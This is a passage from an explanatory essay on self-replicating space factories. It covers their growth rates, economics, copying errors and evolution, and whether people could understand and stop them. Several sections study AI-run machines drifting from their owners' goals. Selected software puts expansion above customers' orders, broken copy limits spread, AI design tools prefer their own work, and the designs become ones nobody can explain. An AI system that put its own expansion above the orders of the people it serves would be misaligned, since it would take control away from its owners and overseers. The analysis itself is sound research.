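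A better power supply could raise that maximum considerably. Most of a solar panel's mass is there to help it survive decades outdoors, so *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026) proposes thin perovskite panels that last only a year. The system, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. Including the factories that build it and their construction delays, it could double in 16 days. A one-year lifetime hardly matters for this system, but it would be too short for the lunar factory, which needs 15 months to recover the energy used to build it.

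The 16-day figure covers only the power system and assumes abundant robot labour. Robots and chips need longer supply chains and could be more of a constraint, according to the same analysis. On the Moon, energy storage would have to last through a 354-hour night.

### Overtaking human energy use

If replicators start with a power of P₀ and grow at the rate r, while people start with H and grow at the rate g, the two are equal when P₀e^(rt) = He^(gt). Solving for the time gives

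t = ln(H/P₀) / (r − g).

People use about 20 terawatts. With a 2-megawatt seed, H/P₀ is ten million, and its natural logarithm is 16.1. The results below assume that human energy use grows by 2 per cent a year.

| Doubling time | r − g per year | Time to overtake people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.673 | 24 years |
| 5 years | 0.119 | 136 years |
| 20 years | 0.0147 | 1,100 years |

The last result has no practical meaning. After 1,100 years of 2 per cent growth, people would be using 400,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so their growth would have stopped long before then.

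The size of the seed makes little difference. With a one-year doubling time, a seed ten times as powerful would overtake people only 3.4 years sooner. The growth would also be easy to underestimate for years. After 14 of the 24 years, the machines would use about 33 gigawatts, roughly Britain's electricity demand but only about a thousandth of the world's energy use.

In reality, the growth rates would change over time. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) shows that the smaller quantity then catches up when the difference between the two growth rates, added up over time, reaches the natural logarithm of the starting ratio. For humanoid robots to match the number of humans, starting from 10,000 robots in 2025, that total must reach 13.6.

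If people keep organising production, the model gives about 4 billion humanoids in 2100, compared with 10.2 billion people. If robots also start building robots in 2050, and this adds 4 percentage points to their yearly growth, humanoids equal people in number around 2090. These dates depend on a bank's adoption scenario because no long record of humanoid numbers exists. The model's threshold for self-sustaining growth is more reliable. Each robot must lead to more than one new robot during its working life, which is equivalent to p/e > 1/L.

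### What breaks the exponential

The 24-year result requires r to stay constant through 24 doublings. A limit on imported parts could be enough to prevent that. If rockets can land 10,000 tonnes a year and each new factory is 1 per cent imported by mass, the Moon can gain at most a million tonnes of machinery a year, however many factories are already there, so growth becomes linear. Metzger and colleagues expect even tiny computer chips to become too expensive to launch within a few decades if the industry keeps growing exponentially.

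Transport slows growth even when nothing runs out. A machine that enters service today used energy and materials from the smaller factory of some time τ ago. The growth rate then has to satisfy

r = (p/e) × e^(−rτ) − 1/L,

where the e in e^(−rτ) is the base of natural logarithms, not the embodied energy. In the one-year example, a delay of three months raises the doubling time to 14 months. A delay of 15 months, the coasting time from the middle of the asteroid belt to the Moon, raises it to 1.8 years. That is the worst case, because it assumes that all the material has to make the trip. If only the carbon does, a stockpile would avoid most of the loss.

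Mining limits growth because NASA's proposed factory, a disc 120 metres across, expands only at its edge. To double the disc's area every year, the edge has to advance at about 21 metres a year at first, 670 metres a year after ten doublings, and 21 kilometres a year after twenty. If the diggers can only advance it at a steady 100 metres a year, the area after 20 years is about 1,200 times the original, compared with about a million times under yearly doubling. Sending new seeds to distant sites avoids this limit, as long as the vehicles that carry them also multiply.

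Crowding eventually stops growth anywhere. Ecologists often describe it with the logistic equation,

dM/dt = rM × (1 − M/K),

where K is the largest mass the place can support. Growth falls to half its original rate when M reaches half of K. If 10 per cent efficient solar cells covered the entire Moon, they would produce about 1,300 terawatts, which a 2-megawatt seed would reach after 29 doublings. Metzger and colleagues suggest that space industry could have millions of times the capacity of the United States within a few decades of becoming self-sufficient. The United States uses about 3 terawatts, so even a million times that is more than 200 times all the sunlight that falls on the Moon. Nearly all of that industry would have to be somewhere else, as they intend, and its parts and materials would have to travel much further.

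### Growth rates on record

Real growth rates show which doubling times are plausible. In the table below, the economic figures are approximate. The figures for robot and wartime production come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), and those for the plant and bacterium come from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

| What grew | Doubling time | What it drew on |
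|---|---|---|
| World economy | 23 years | its own output |
| China's economy, 1980–2010 | 7 years | its own output, trade, foreign technology |
| Robot arms made per year | 8 years | the rest of industry |
| Installed solar power | 3 years | the rest of industry |
| Electric-car batteries, 2020–2024 | 1.5 years | the rest of industry |
| Four-legged robots made per year | 10 months | the rest of industry |
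| American fighter planes made per year, Second World War | 8 months | converted car factories |
| Humanoid robots made per year | 6 months | the rest of industry |
| Duckweed | under 2 days | sunlight, air and nutrients in water |
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium | under 10 minutes | rich food |

The growth figure for humanoid robots is weak evidence that machines can multiply quickly. Denain and Rivière put total production at only 16,000 in 2025 and call the trend anomalous, and the makers buy their steel, motors and chips from industries that are barely growing. Output of a single product can double every few months while it is a tiny part of the economy. A replicator with full closure also has to double its mines, power plants and workshops, so national economies are a better comparison.

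Living things show that physics allows much faster growth. Dry plant matter stores about 18 megajoules per kilogram, so by the energy equation, duckweed that doubles in two days stores energy at about 72 watts per kilogram of dry mass. That is 14 times the example factory's power per kilogram, and duckweed's material takes an eleventh of the energy to make. Duckweed grows so fast because it is thin, sits in full sunlight and is made of ingredients that need little refining. A machine that needs steel, glass and silicon can also be thin, as Moore proposed, but its materials need much more refining.

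### Could industry on Earth double every year?

Economies grow slowly partly because nobody can manufacture workers. If robots did all the work, an economy could in principle grow like a replicator, and researchers have argued since 2025 about how fast. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes a path to such an economy in which AI first directs human workers and robots then take over the physical work. They expected robot-run industry to double in about a year at first, and faster as the technology improved.

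Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure from government statistics that list what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. The calculation assumes AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, but otherwise keeps the production methods of 2017. It looks for the fastest rate g at which all the industries can grow together if they reinvest everything:

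x = (A + D + gK) x.

Here x lists each industry's output, A gives the materials and services it uses up, D the replacements for worn equipment, and K the equipment it needs. John von Neumann showed how to find the largest possible g. With a single industry, the equation reduces to g = (1 − A − D)/K. For example, if an industry uses up half its output, uses a tenth to replace worn equipment, and needs 50 cents' worth of equipment for every dollar of yearly output, it could grow at a rate of 0.8 per year and double in about ten months.

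For the real tables, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives doubling times between nine months and 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. These figures allow for poorer ores and average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. If people consume half the output, the doubling time becomes 20 months, according to Binder, and without fossil fuels it is closer to two years at today's costs. Growth would start slowly because today's economy has few machines for making machines. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

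Power plants, buildings and heavy machinery hold the growth rate down more than robots do, because they take much longer to pay for themselves. Binder calculates that a 30,000-dollar robot working around the clock in place of labour at 30 dollars an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly estimates that a robot able to replace a worker on 50,000 dollars a year could earn its owner 250,000.

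Estimates of how quickly robot production could start differ by a factor of about a hundred. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd considers converting car factories. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 million tonnes. If half that mass became 80-kilogram robots, the factories would produce about 840 million robots a year. Todd also expects the cost per robot, now about 100,000 dollars, to fall by a fifth with each doubling of production, so ten doublings would bring it to about 11,000 dollars.

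Denain and Rivière based their estimate on components rather than mass. They found that the world makes only enough precision gearboxes for about 500,000 humanoids a year. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030. Their figure is more convincing than Todd's because the steel used by a car factory doesn't supply the gearboxes that humanoids need, but they deliberately leave out the help robots could give in building more robots.

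The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) raise a broader version of the same problem in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They argue that "weak links" restrain explosive growth because production needs many different tasks, and the tasks that improve slowly limit total output however fast the others become. Binder replies that if people still have to do one task in 20, the workers released from the other 19 can move to that one. Output could then grow twentyfold before labor ran short, and engineers would probably have automated the remaining task by then.

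Binder's answer works much less well in space, because a lunar factory has no workers freed from other tasks. Somebody on Earth would have to do the remaining task by radio, or rockets would have to bring the missing parts, which could include chips. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a reader suggested that chip plants could become the bottleneck even on Earth by the fourth doubling. The reply was that chips make up too small a share of the equipment for that, but a factory can still stop if it lacks a part that makes up only a small share of its equipment.

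Other sceptics doubt that the robots will be ready soon. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which computers automate a cognitive task after 11.5 years and a physical one after 92 years. The gap depends entirely on two assumptions: that the physical task needs ten million times as much computation, and that the supply of computation grows by 22 per cent a year. If the supply doubled every year instead, the gap would shrink from about 80 years to 23. The example shows how a long delay could arise but is weak evidence that it will.

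In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee estimate when AI systems could keep growing in number even if every human died, a milestone close to full closure. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist, puts the chance within 20 years below 10 per cent, and his median estimate is 50 years.

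Lee's main reasons are that robots break down too often and that much of what chip workers know isn't in any textbook. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart its plants. Cotra expects companies to train AI on that knowledge because it's profitable, and thinks AI will get better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Lee's point about breakdowns is the more serious one for a lunar factory, because better AI would help less with them.

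Ege Erdil, one of the best-known sceptics, disagrees more about timing than about what automation could eventually do. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine counterarguments and concluded that growth about ten times faster than today's is plausible, but that high confidence is unwarranted. They left physical bottlenecks as an open question. Erdil later argued that AI would take decades to transform the economy. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, by an engineer who builds AI systems, interprets this argument as assuming that chip production, power supplies and other physical capital can grow only so fast.

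A doubling time of about a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for fully automated industry on Earth, though nobody knows when full automation will arrive. The fastest lunar designs look optimistic by comparison. A factory on Earth can draw on rich ores, air, water and hundreds of specialised industries. A lunar factory would have none of these, so NASA's figure of two years is easier to believe than the four months in Ellery's design.

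### When space would be the better place

The crossover calculation assumed that human energy use grows by 2 per cent a year while lunar factories double annually. But the robots and software that could run a lunar factory could also run factories on Earth, where industry is already ten million times the size of the seed. If industry on Earth grew at 0.59 per year, equivalent to the 1.2-year doubling time, the lunar factories would need 156 years to catch up instead of 24. They would never catch up if industry on Earth grew at least as fast as they did.

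Growth on Earth would have to stop before machines in space could catch up. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy people capture today, and that space could supply a billion times more than that. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, Earth would reach its limit of 60,000 terawatts in about 14 years. A lunar seed started at the same time would be producing about 25 gigawatts by then. Its descendants would match Earth's output in about year 35, but they would have to build most of their solar collectors in open space because the whole Moon receives less sunlight than that.

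People would probably stop much earlier, since 60,000 terawatts is about a third of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. If they stopped at 30 times today's energy use to keep room for farms and forests, the lunar factories would catch up after 28 years. The choice of limit would therefore shift the crossover by only a few years. Unlike in Moravec's scenario, industry would expand on Earth first and then move into space for lack of room. By then it could send a much larger seed. A 2-gigawatt seed would need ten fewer doublings than a 2-megawatt one.

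Manufacturing in space might outcompete manufacturing on Earth sooner for products used in space, such as the satellites Musk wants to build on the Moon, because leaving the Moon takes little energy. Better sunlight is a smaller advantage. A solar panel on a lunar polar ridge gets perhaps four times as much sunlight as one in a desert on Earth, but a factory in the desert can buy its copper. Regulation could also drive industry off the planet. Moravec expected high taxes on dangerous plants to have this effect, but Binder thinks factories would move to more permissive states or countries, which would be much cheaper than moving to the Moon.

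### Who pays, and who gets ahead

Launching the seed could be the cheapest part of the project. Delivering Metzger and colleagues' 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment to the Moon would require launching 48 to 164 tonnes to low Earth orbit, which would cost 67 to 230 million dollars at Shubov's price. This excludes the costs of developing the machines and controlling them from Earth for years, both of which could be far larger.

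Investors usually compare projects by their net present value, which divides the profit expected in year i by (1 + d)^i, where d is the yearly return they could earn elsewhere. At 10 per cent, a dollar of profit in 24 years is worth about ten cents today. Ellery, in *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, argues that replicators offset this discounting because their output grows faster than the discount. If each machine makes two more every six months, one machine becomes 531,441 in six years.

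The arithmetic supports this even with slower growth. Suppose a company spends 10 billion dollars on a seed factory that doubles every year, and sells nothing for 24 years. To match a 10 per cent annual return, the resulting 16.8 million factories would together have to be worth 98 billion dollars, so 6,000 dollars each would be enough. If the project had only a 5 per cent chance of success, 120,000 dollars each would be enough.

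The weak point is the assumption that anyone would pay for the output. Sixteen million factories would produce far more than any existing space market could buy, and prices would fall as the factories multiplied. Investors would also want income earlier, and selling output instead of reinvesting it slows growth. If the example factory sold half its output, its doubling time would rise from one year to 2.4, and overtaking human energy use would take 59 years instead of 24. Ellery concedes that attracting capital will be difficult and suggests selling spin-off products along the way. As long as robots on Earth can pay for themselves in weeks, private investors have little reason to wait for returns from the Moon. A government that wanted a lunar industry for strategic reasons might accept the delay.

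Whoever paid for the factories would presumably own them, which affects whether the factories could be said to have outpaced people. Machines have long used more energy than human bodies. The bodies of all 8 billion people run on about 0.8 terawatts, while the human economy uses 20, most of it in machines. People also own the world's roughly 1.7 billion motor vehicles and decide where they go, so nobody thinks cars have outpaced humanity. Zaccone and colleagues likewise say that robots could outnumber people without gaining political power or displacing anyone.

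Even if the machines worked exactly as instructed, the small group that owned them could outpace everyone else. Binder points out that if industry doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times the production of its rival. Its government would also need fewer workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

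## How quickly the machines would change

Factories could keep doubling for thirty years without changing if every copy matched the seed, as Moore wanted. Moravec's scenario requires the machines to change, because they outpace people by becoming better machines. They might improve through blind evolution or directed redesign. These processes run at such different speeds that "the machines would evolve quickly" means little unless the writer says which one is involved.

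### Copying errors

Blind evolution requires that machines differ from one another, that their copies inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how many copies they make. Von Neumann's tape allows inheritance, since a change on the tape passes to every later generation. Whether machines would differ depends on how accurately they copy the tape.

NASA estimated that a factory that starts from soil would need up to a trillion bits of instructions. If L is the number of bits and u is the chance that any one of them ends up wrong without detection, a copy contains u × L undetected errors on average. For a trillion bits, with one undetected error per 10¹⁵ bits, that is 10¹² / 10¹⁵ = 0.001 errors per copy, so about one copy in 1,000 would differ from its parent.

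That error rate is a target. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, a paper on keeping lunar replicators under control, Ellery and Eiben call 10⁻¹⁵ desirable and 10⁻⁹ routine for space systems. At 10⁻⁹, each copy of a trillion-bit description would contain about 1,000 errors. More checking easily closes the gap, as the table shows for a description of that length. The table assumes that each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong and that errors are independent.

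| Protection | Extra memory | Copies with an undetected error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | all |
| Hamming code | 75% | 1 in 190,000 |
| Three copies and a vote | 200% | 1 in 330,000 |
| Checksums on blocks | under 0.01% | 1 in 18 million billion |

With voting, a bit comes out wrong only if at least two of the three copies are wrong, which has a probability of about 3u². A Hamming code adds three check bits to every four bits of data, and the pattern of failed checks shows which bit to correct. A checksum is a number calculated from a block of data, so it nearly always changes if the data change. Suppose the factory divides its description into a million blocks and gives each a 64-bit checksum. About 1,000 blocks in each copy will contain an error, and the copier will detect the mismatched checksums and copy those blocks again. A damaged block has one chance in 2⁶⁴ of passing, so an error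 would go undetected about once in 18 million billion copies. That many factories of 100 tonnes each would weigh three quarters as much as the asteroid belt.

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, credits the physicist Frank Tipler with proposing, before these designs, built-in restrictions that would stop a mutated probe from working. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. He notes that every bit in ordinary computer memory leaks away, and the computer keeps rewriting it almost without error. He also compares copying probes with dividing human cells. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, while filling the Galaxy would take only about 100 billion copies, so he concludes that the whole mission should carry about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.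 The argument from computer memory is stronger, because the comparison with cells works only if copying a probe is no more likely to go wrong than dividing a cell, which nobody can check yet.

Ellery (2024) argues in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* that coding can reduce mutation to any chosen level, because repairing a bit takes far less energy than repairing DNA. Ellery adds that probes need only 23 generations to spread through the Galaxy. If each probe makes two copies per generation, 23 generations produce 94 billion probes, roughly one per star. But having few generations limits errors much more in a single line of descent than in the whole population. If one copy in 1,000 is altered, a line of 23 copies has a 2.3 per cent chance of containing any error, while the whole population would have had about 94 million new errors. Checksums would therefore have to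 keep rare mutants from appearing.

The equipment that does the checking also has to be copied. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) compares this with DNA repair, where the genes for the repair enzymes can themselves mutate. A checker built with a fault could approve a damaged tape. One remedy is to have several machines check each copy. People on Earth could also keep a checksum of the entire description, short enough to fit on one line of text, and compare it by radio with the checksum from each new factory. Ellery and Eiben were more cautious than Ellery was in the later paper. They thought some divergence was inevitable in a growing population, and that coding might only slow evolution.

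### How long selection takes

Suppose an error does produce a better factory, one that makes 10 per cent more copies per generation than the others. Each generation multiplies the ratio of new factories to old ones by about e^s, where s is the advantage, here 0.1. To go from one machine in a population of N to all but one, the ratio has to rise from about 1/N to about N. This takes

t = (2 ln N) / s

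generations. For a million machines, it comes to 2 × 13.8 / 0.1 = 276 generations, or nearly three centuries at one generation a year. A factory that made twice as many copies as the others would still need 40 generations.

The variant may also disappear before it spreads. In the standard model, where the number of offspring varies at random, a single mutant with a 10 per cent advantage has only about an 18 per cent chance of founding a lasting line.

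The formula applies to a population of constant size in which every machine is replaced each generation. If the machines last ten years, only a tenth of them are replaced each year, and the 276 years become 2,760. In a rapidly growing population, selection has little time to work, and growth mostly multiplies the designs that existed at the start. Suppose the factories double every year and one of the first thousand, built in year 10, has a growth rate 10 per cent above the rest. By year 30, only 0.4 per cent of the billion factories would carry the improvement.

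Errors that remove a limit on copying can spread much faster. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) considers giving each machine a counter that stops it after a set number of copies. The counter is modelled on the telomere, a cap on the end of a chromosome that shortens each time a human cell divides and stops division after about 50 rounds. Ellery finds that these counters are vulnerable to the same kind of failure that leads to cancer in cells. If counters kept the number of factories at a million, but one factory's counter broke and its descendants doubled every year, they would number about a million after 20 years. Ellery's later paper therefore suggests giving the strongest error protection to instructions such as the one that sets the number of offspring.

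### Why most errors break the machine

A machine's description contains many numbers that have to agree with each other. Suppose it gives the diameter of a shaft as a 16-bit number, in hundredths of a millimetre, and the shaft fits its bearing if it is within 0.05 millimetres of the right size. An error in any one of the three lowest bits changes the diameter by 0.04 millimetres or less, so the shaft still fits. An error in any of the other 13 produces a shaft that doesn't fit, and an error in the highest bit changes the diameter by more than 30 centimetres. A slightly thicker shaft might be an improvement if the bearing were also larger, but the tape records the bearing's size separately, so a single error would not change both.

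Living things tolerate mutations better than machines do. *Epistasis as a Determinant of the HIV-1 Protease's Robustness to Mutation* cites experiments on two proteins in which 84 and 65 per cent of single changes left the protein working. In a growing animal, muscles and blood vessels also adjust to a longer bone. Ellery and Eiben suggest using the brittleness of machine descriptions as a safeguard, by designing replicators so that every mutation stops them from working. Encrypting the description would come close to this, because one wrong bit garbles a whole block of the decoded description.

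Brittleness also makes improvements rare. Suppose a million factories each make one copy a year, one copy in 1,000 has an error, and one error in 10,000 is useful. A useful error would then occur every ten years on average, and one that survived its first few generations would occur about every 57 years. The share of useful errors is a guess, but each improvement would still take centuries to spread even if that share were a hundred times larger.

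Too many errors can also destroy a good design. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that, at any given error rate, selection can maintain only a limited amount of information. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, explain this limit, the error threshold, with just two types. The fitter type has w₁ offspring, of which a fraction μ₁ are mutants. The other has w₂ offspring and loses a fraction μ₂. The fitter type persists only while

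w₁(1 − μ₁) > w₂(1 − μ₂).

For a long description, the share of error-free copies is about e^(−uL). If the original design makes σ times as many offspring as its mutants, and further errors in the mutants make no difference, it persists only while

uL < ln σ.

An original with a 10 per cent advantage needs uL below 0.095. For a trillion bits, u must be below about 10⁻¹³. A factory that reached the 10⁻¹⁵ target would be well within this limit, but one that copied with an error rate of 10⁻⁹ and no further checks would far exceed it.

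Crossing the threshold doesn't necessarily kill the population. Bull and colleagues stress that the fittest type gives way to a less fit one that withstands errors better, and that extinction happens only when no type can replace itself. If each factory builds ten copies in its lifetime, the design survives as long as more than one in ten of those copies is free of serious errors. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, adds that most work on the threshold unrealistically assumes that no mutations are lethal. This assumption would be especially unrealistic for factories, because most mutant factories would never make a copy. Errors would therefore waste a lot of machinery without slowly degrading the design.

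### Errors in the tools

Replicators could decline even with perfect software. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, considers errors in machinery that makes more machinery. Cells have this problem because ribosomes, which build proteins, are partly made of proteins themselves, so a faulty ribosome may build faultier ones. In mathematical models from the 1970s, the errors either grow until protein production collapses or settle at a steady level, depending on how accurate the ribosomes are. In healthy cells they settle. Kowald argues that in replicators they would keep growing until the machines' lines died out.

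To illustrate this, he assumes that each generation works 95 per cent as well as the one before. The quality of generation n is S = 0.95ⁿ, and the time needed to make a copy is

T = k / (S − 0.1),

where k sets the overall speed. As quality falls towards 10 per cent, copying takes longer and longer, and it stops after 45 generations. With stars 5 light years apart, Kowald's probes would cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000, and would never get beyond 225.

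The same figures would slow a lunar industry well before generation 45. If the first copy took a year, a line of 24 generations would take 54 years instead of 24. The factory could reduce the delay by having its earliest and best machines do most of the copying for as long as they lasted.

But the 5 per cent loss is an assumption. Suppose the typical error in a part is x millimetres in one generation and ax + b in the next, where a is the share of the error that the new tools inherit and b is the error added in making them. Starting from zero error, if a is 1 and b is 0.01, the error grows by 0.01 millimetres per generation and reaches 0.45 millimetres after 45 generations. If a is 0.5 instead, the error never exceeds 0.02 millimetres. How much error builds up depends on whether a factory can measure its parts against something other than its own worn tools.

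Engineers have long known how to make accurate references without copying existing ones. A machinist can make three flat plates from three uneven ones by rubbing them together in alternating pairs, since only flat surfaces fit in every combination. A laser locked to an atomic transition gives the same wavelength on the Moon as on Earth, so it can serve as a length standard that doesn't wear out. A replicator using such methods wouldn't have to inherit its parent's errors, though it would have to build or import the instruments.

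Kowald concedes that a line of probes could in principle avoid the decline, but he doubts that anyone would build such probes, because inspection takes time and extra machinery. He argues that designers who live for a few centuries, or at most a few thousand years, would prefer faster probes that fail after the designers are dead. This is reasonable for probes that take 500 years to make a copy. But the owners of a lunar factory that copies itself every year would have a reason to inspect the copies, because they would live to see the twentieth generation and would lose most of their investment if it failed.

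### Machines that take other machines apart

Some researchers have asked what would happen if a mutant began using other replicators as raw material. This fault is plausible because a finished machine is much richer in refined metal than any rock, and any factory that recycles scrap already has the equipment to take machines apart. A single error in how it recognises scrap could lead it to dismantle working machines.

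Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, took such mutants as given and asked whether they could explain why nobody has seen alien probes. He simulated 500 stars, with predators and prey travelling between neighbours. Around each star, the numbers of prey R and predators P follow equations that ecologists use for animals:

dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = cRP − mP.

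Here b is the rate at which prey multiply, K the number of prey the star can support, d the rate at which predators destroy prey, c the rate at which predators multiply by destroying prey, and m the predators' death rate. With Forgan's figures for a single star, the numbers rise and fall over several million years, then settle at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators, though the star could support 20,000 prey. Forgan concluded that plenty of probes would still be left to see, and the other arrangements he tried didn't change this.

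His predators starve when the prey run out. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, thought this unlikely, since a mutant predator would probably still be able to mine. When they let predators use raw materials too, the original probes died out and the predators continued to grow exponentially. In their example, this happened even though the original probes, when left alone, multiplied faster than the predators, at a rate of 0.99 compared with 0.75.

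The revised model fits lunar factories better, because a mutant factory would still have its diggers and furnaces. If the model is right, predation would change which machines exist without stopping their growth. Wiley objects that predators could never catch prey that spread outwards at full speed, but this applies only between stars, since on the Moon a robot could drive to the next factory. None of these models estimates how often such mutants would arise, and good checksums might prevent them entirely.

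### Selection without copying errors

Selection could act on replicators that copy their tapes perfectly, as long as they behave differently and pass the behaviour on. Suppose two otherwise identical factories start together. One reinvests all its output and doubles every year, while the other sells half its output and doubles every 2.4 years. After 24 years, the first has 16.8 million descendants and the second has 1,024, so factories that reinvest everything make up almost the entire population. This takeover requires no copying errors and is more than ten times as fast as that of the useful mutation.

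Goals could spread in the same way. A factory whose software gave more weight to expansion than to its customers' orders would leave more copies. If the software learns from experience and the factory copies the trained version into its offspring, the offspring inherit what the software has learned, much as a machine copied by inspection inherits its parent's repairs. Ellery and Eiben would prevent this by freezing the settings of each machine's neural network before the machine starts work, but they admit that the network needs some adjustment because the hardware never comes out exactly the same.

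Moravec expected selection of this kind to matter most in the long run. He suggested that machines which constantly redesign themselves would keep a "constitution" of general principles that they rarely change. Machines with more effective constitutions would become more common, so the constitutions would evolve slowly even as the hardware changed completely. He hoped selection would favour decency, because long-lived machines with good memories would prefer to deal with partners they trusted. This could happen among machines that need to trade, but a factory with full closure needs no trading partners, and in the example above the factory that served customers fell behind.

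An owner can prevent this selection by enforcing the same policy at every factory. Selection becomes a serious possibility when factories have different owners or make their own investment decisions.

### Leaps that organisms cannot make

Directed redesign avoids the main restriction on blind evolution, which is that nearly every intermediate step has to work. If a thicker shaft helps only with a wider bearing, for example, both entries on the tape have to change in the same copy. An engineer can change both in a minute. If each change has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of occurring by error in any one copy, a million factories copying themselves once a year would take about 10²⁴ years to produce both together.

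Moravec's argument depends on this freedom. Besides the change from vacuum tubes to transistors, he cites bridges, which went from stone to iron but kept the arch. His machines would also trade designs. A factory in the asteroid belt could send the design for a better motor to one on the Moon as a file, whereas an animal can't acquire a better eye from an unrelated species. Every factory could start building the new motor as soon as the file arrived, so a better variant wouldn't have to outbreed the others over 276 generations.

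Software can already do some of this work. Ellery and Eiben cite unpublished work from 2010 that used a genetic algorithm, a program that varies designs and keeps the best ones, to design the chassis of a planetary rover. The program chose the number and size of the wheels, the vehicle's weight and other features. It scored each design by its pulling force, which it calculated from a model of how vehicles move over soil.

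This is directed redesign because people chose the goal, although the program reached it by variation and selection. A simulated generation needs no ore or furnace. If each one took a minute, 276 generations would take less than five hours instead of nearly three centuries. But such a program improves only what the score measures. A chassis with excellent pulling force could still have wheels that wear out quickly in lunar dust.

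Today's AI is far more general than that program and could do more of the design work. It might still have weaknesses, such as mostly reusing existing ideas or preferring its own designs to better ones by people.

An AI's tendency to reuse ideas would matter less in a factory than in research. Replacing copper windings with aluminium is an old idea, and a lunar industry could improve for years by applying other old ideas. Recent results in mathematics also suggest that AI can go beyond familiar ideas in some fields. An AI's preference for its own work would be more worrying, because a factory that uses the same software to design, test and judge a part could approve a bad design and build it thousands of times.

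Software could therefore plausibly make machine design much faster, but the rover example doesn't show how quickly it could improve a working digger or furnace.

### Testing, retooling and old machines

Suppose each new version of a machine takes six months to design, three to build and three to test. If software designs it a hundred times faster, the six months shrink to less than two days, but the whole cycle only shrinks from twelve months to about six. If better-chosen tests also halved the testing time, the cycle would fall to a little over four and a half months. After that, only faster building or testing would shorten it much further.

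Some tests take less time when there are more machines. To be 95 per cent confident that a pump runs for an average of at least ten years between random failures, engineers need about 30 pump-years of testing without a failure. They could get them from 30 pumps in a year or 360 in a month. A large population of factories would be a great advantage because it could try thousands of designs at once. But running 360 pumps for a month can't reveal a seal that always fails in its fifth year. Engineers can run the pumps hotter or faster to age them, provided that they know how the extra stress relates to normal wear. Simulations also depend on knowledge of real conditions. Moravec expected robots to practise in simulated worlds, but he thought the simulators would need large amounts of data from the real world. Nobody has years of data on bearings in lunar dust.

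How hard it is to retool depends on what changes. NASA's factory would make plaster moulds for its parts anyway, so a new shape would need little more than a new file. A new material could require another mine, another chemical process and different furnaces. The leaps that Moravec admired are therefore the hardest changes to make. Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor in 1947 and the first commercial transistor radio went on sale in 1954, but manufacturers were still putting vacuum tubes into some television sets in the 1970s.

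Retooling also interrupts growth. Suppose a factory that doubles every year stops for two months to adopt a design that grows 10 per cent faster. It needs to run the new design for 20 months to catch up with an identical factory that didn't stop. If a better design comes out before then, the factory may grow more by skipping the first. Machines that rebuilt themselves every few months could fall behind cruder machines that kept copying themselves.

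How quickly a new version replaces the machines already at work depends on how fast their population is growing. If the factories double every year and build only the new version, the old one makes up half the total after one year, an eighth after three and a thousandth after ten. If the population has stopped growing and machines last ten years on average, it takes seven years to replace half of them. Meanwhile, the workshops have to keep making spare parts for both versions. Software is the exception, since one radio message could change the behaviour of every factory on the Moon within seconds, while their hardware stayed the same for years.

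Replicators in space would not necessarily improve faster than machines on Earth. The AI that redesigned them could run on Earth, where there are far more computers, and could improve factories there too. Radio would carry good designs in both directions. Space would be better mainly for physical experiments that need a vacuum, a lot of room or a safe distance from people.

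## Whether people could understand and stop them

A factory that receives a better motor design every few months would soon be full of parts that no person had designed. Platt writes that in Moravec's scenario, people would find the machines' intelligence incomprehensible. That could mean that nobody can explain how a machine works, that nobody can predict what it will do, or that nobody can check whether it is safe. People often manage without an explanation. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how they work, but an anaesthetist can predict what a dose will do and watch the patient for trouble.

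### Designs that nobody can explain

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a genetic algorithm to configure a chip whose connections software can change. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, using 100 logic cells and no clock. A computer loaded 50 random configurations onto the chip one at a time, scored them, and bred the next 50 from the best. Within 5,000 generations this produced a working circuit, but Thompson could not at first explain how it worked. Some cells had no path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he disabled them.

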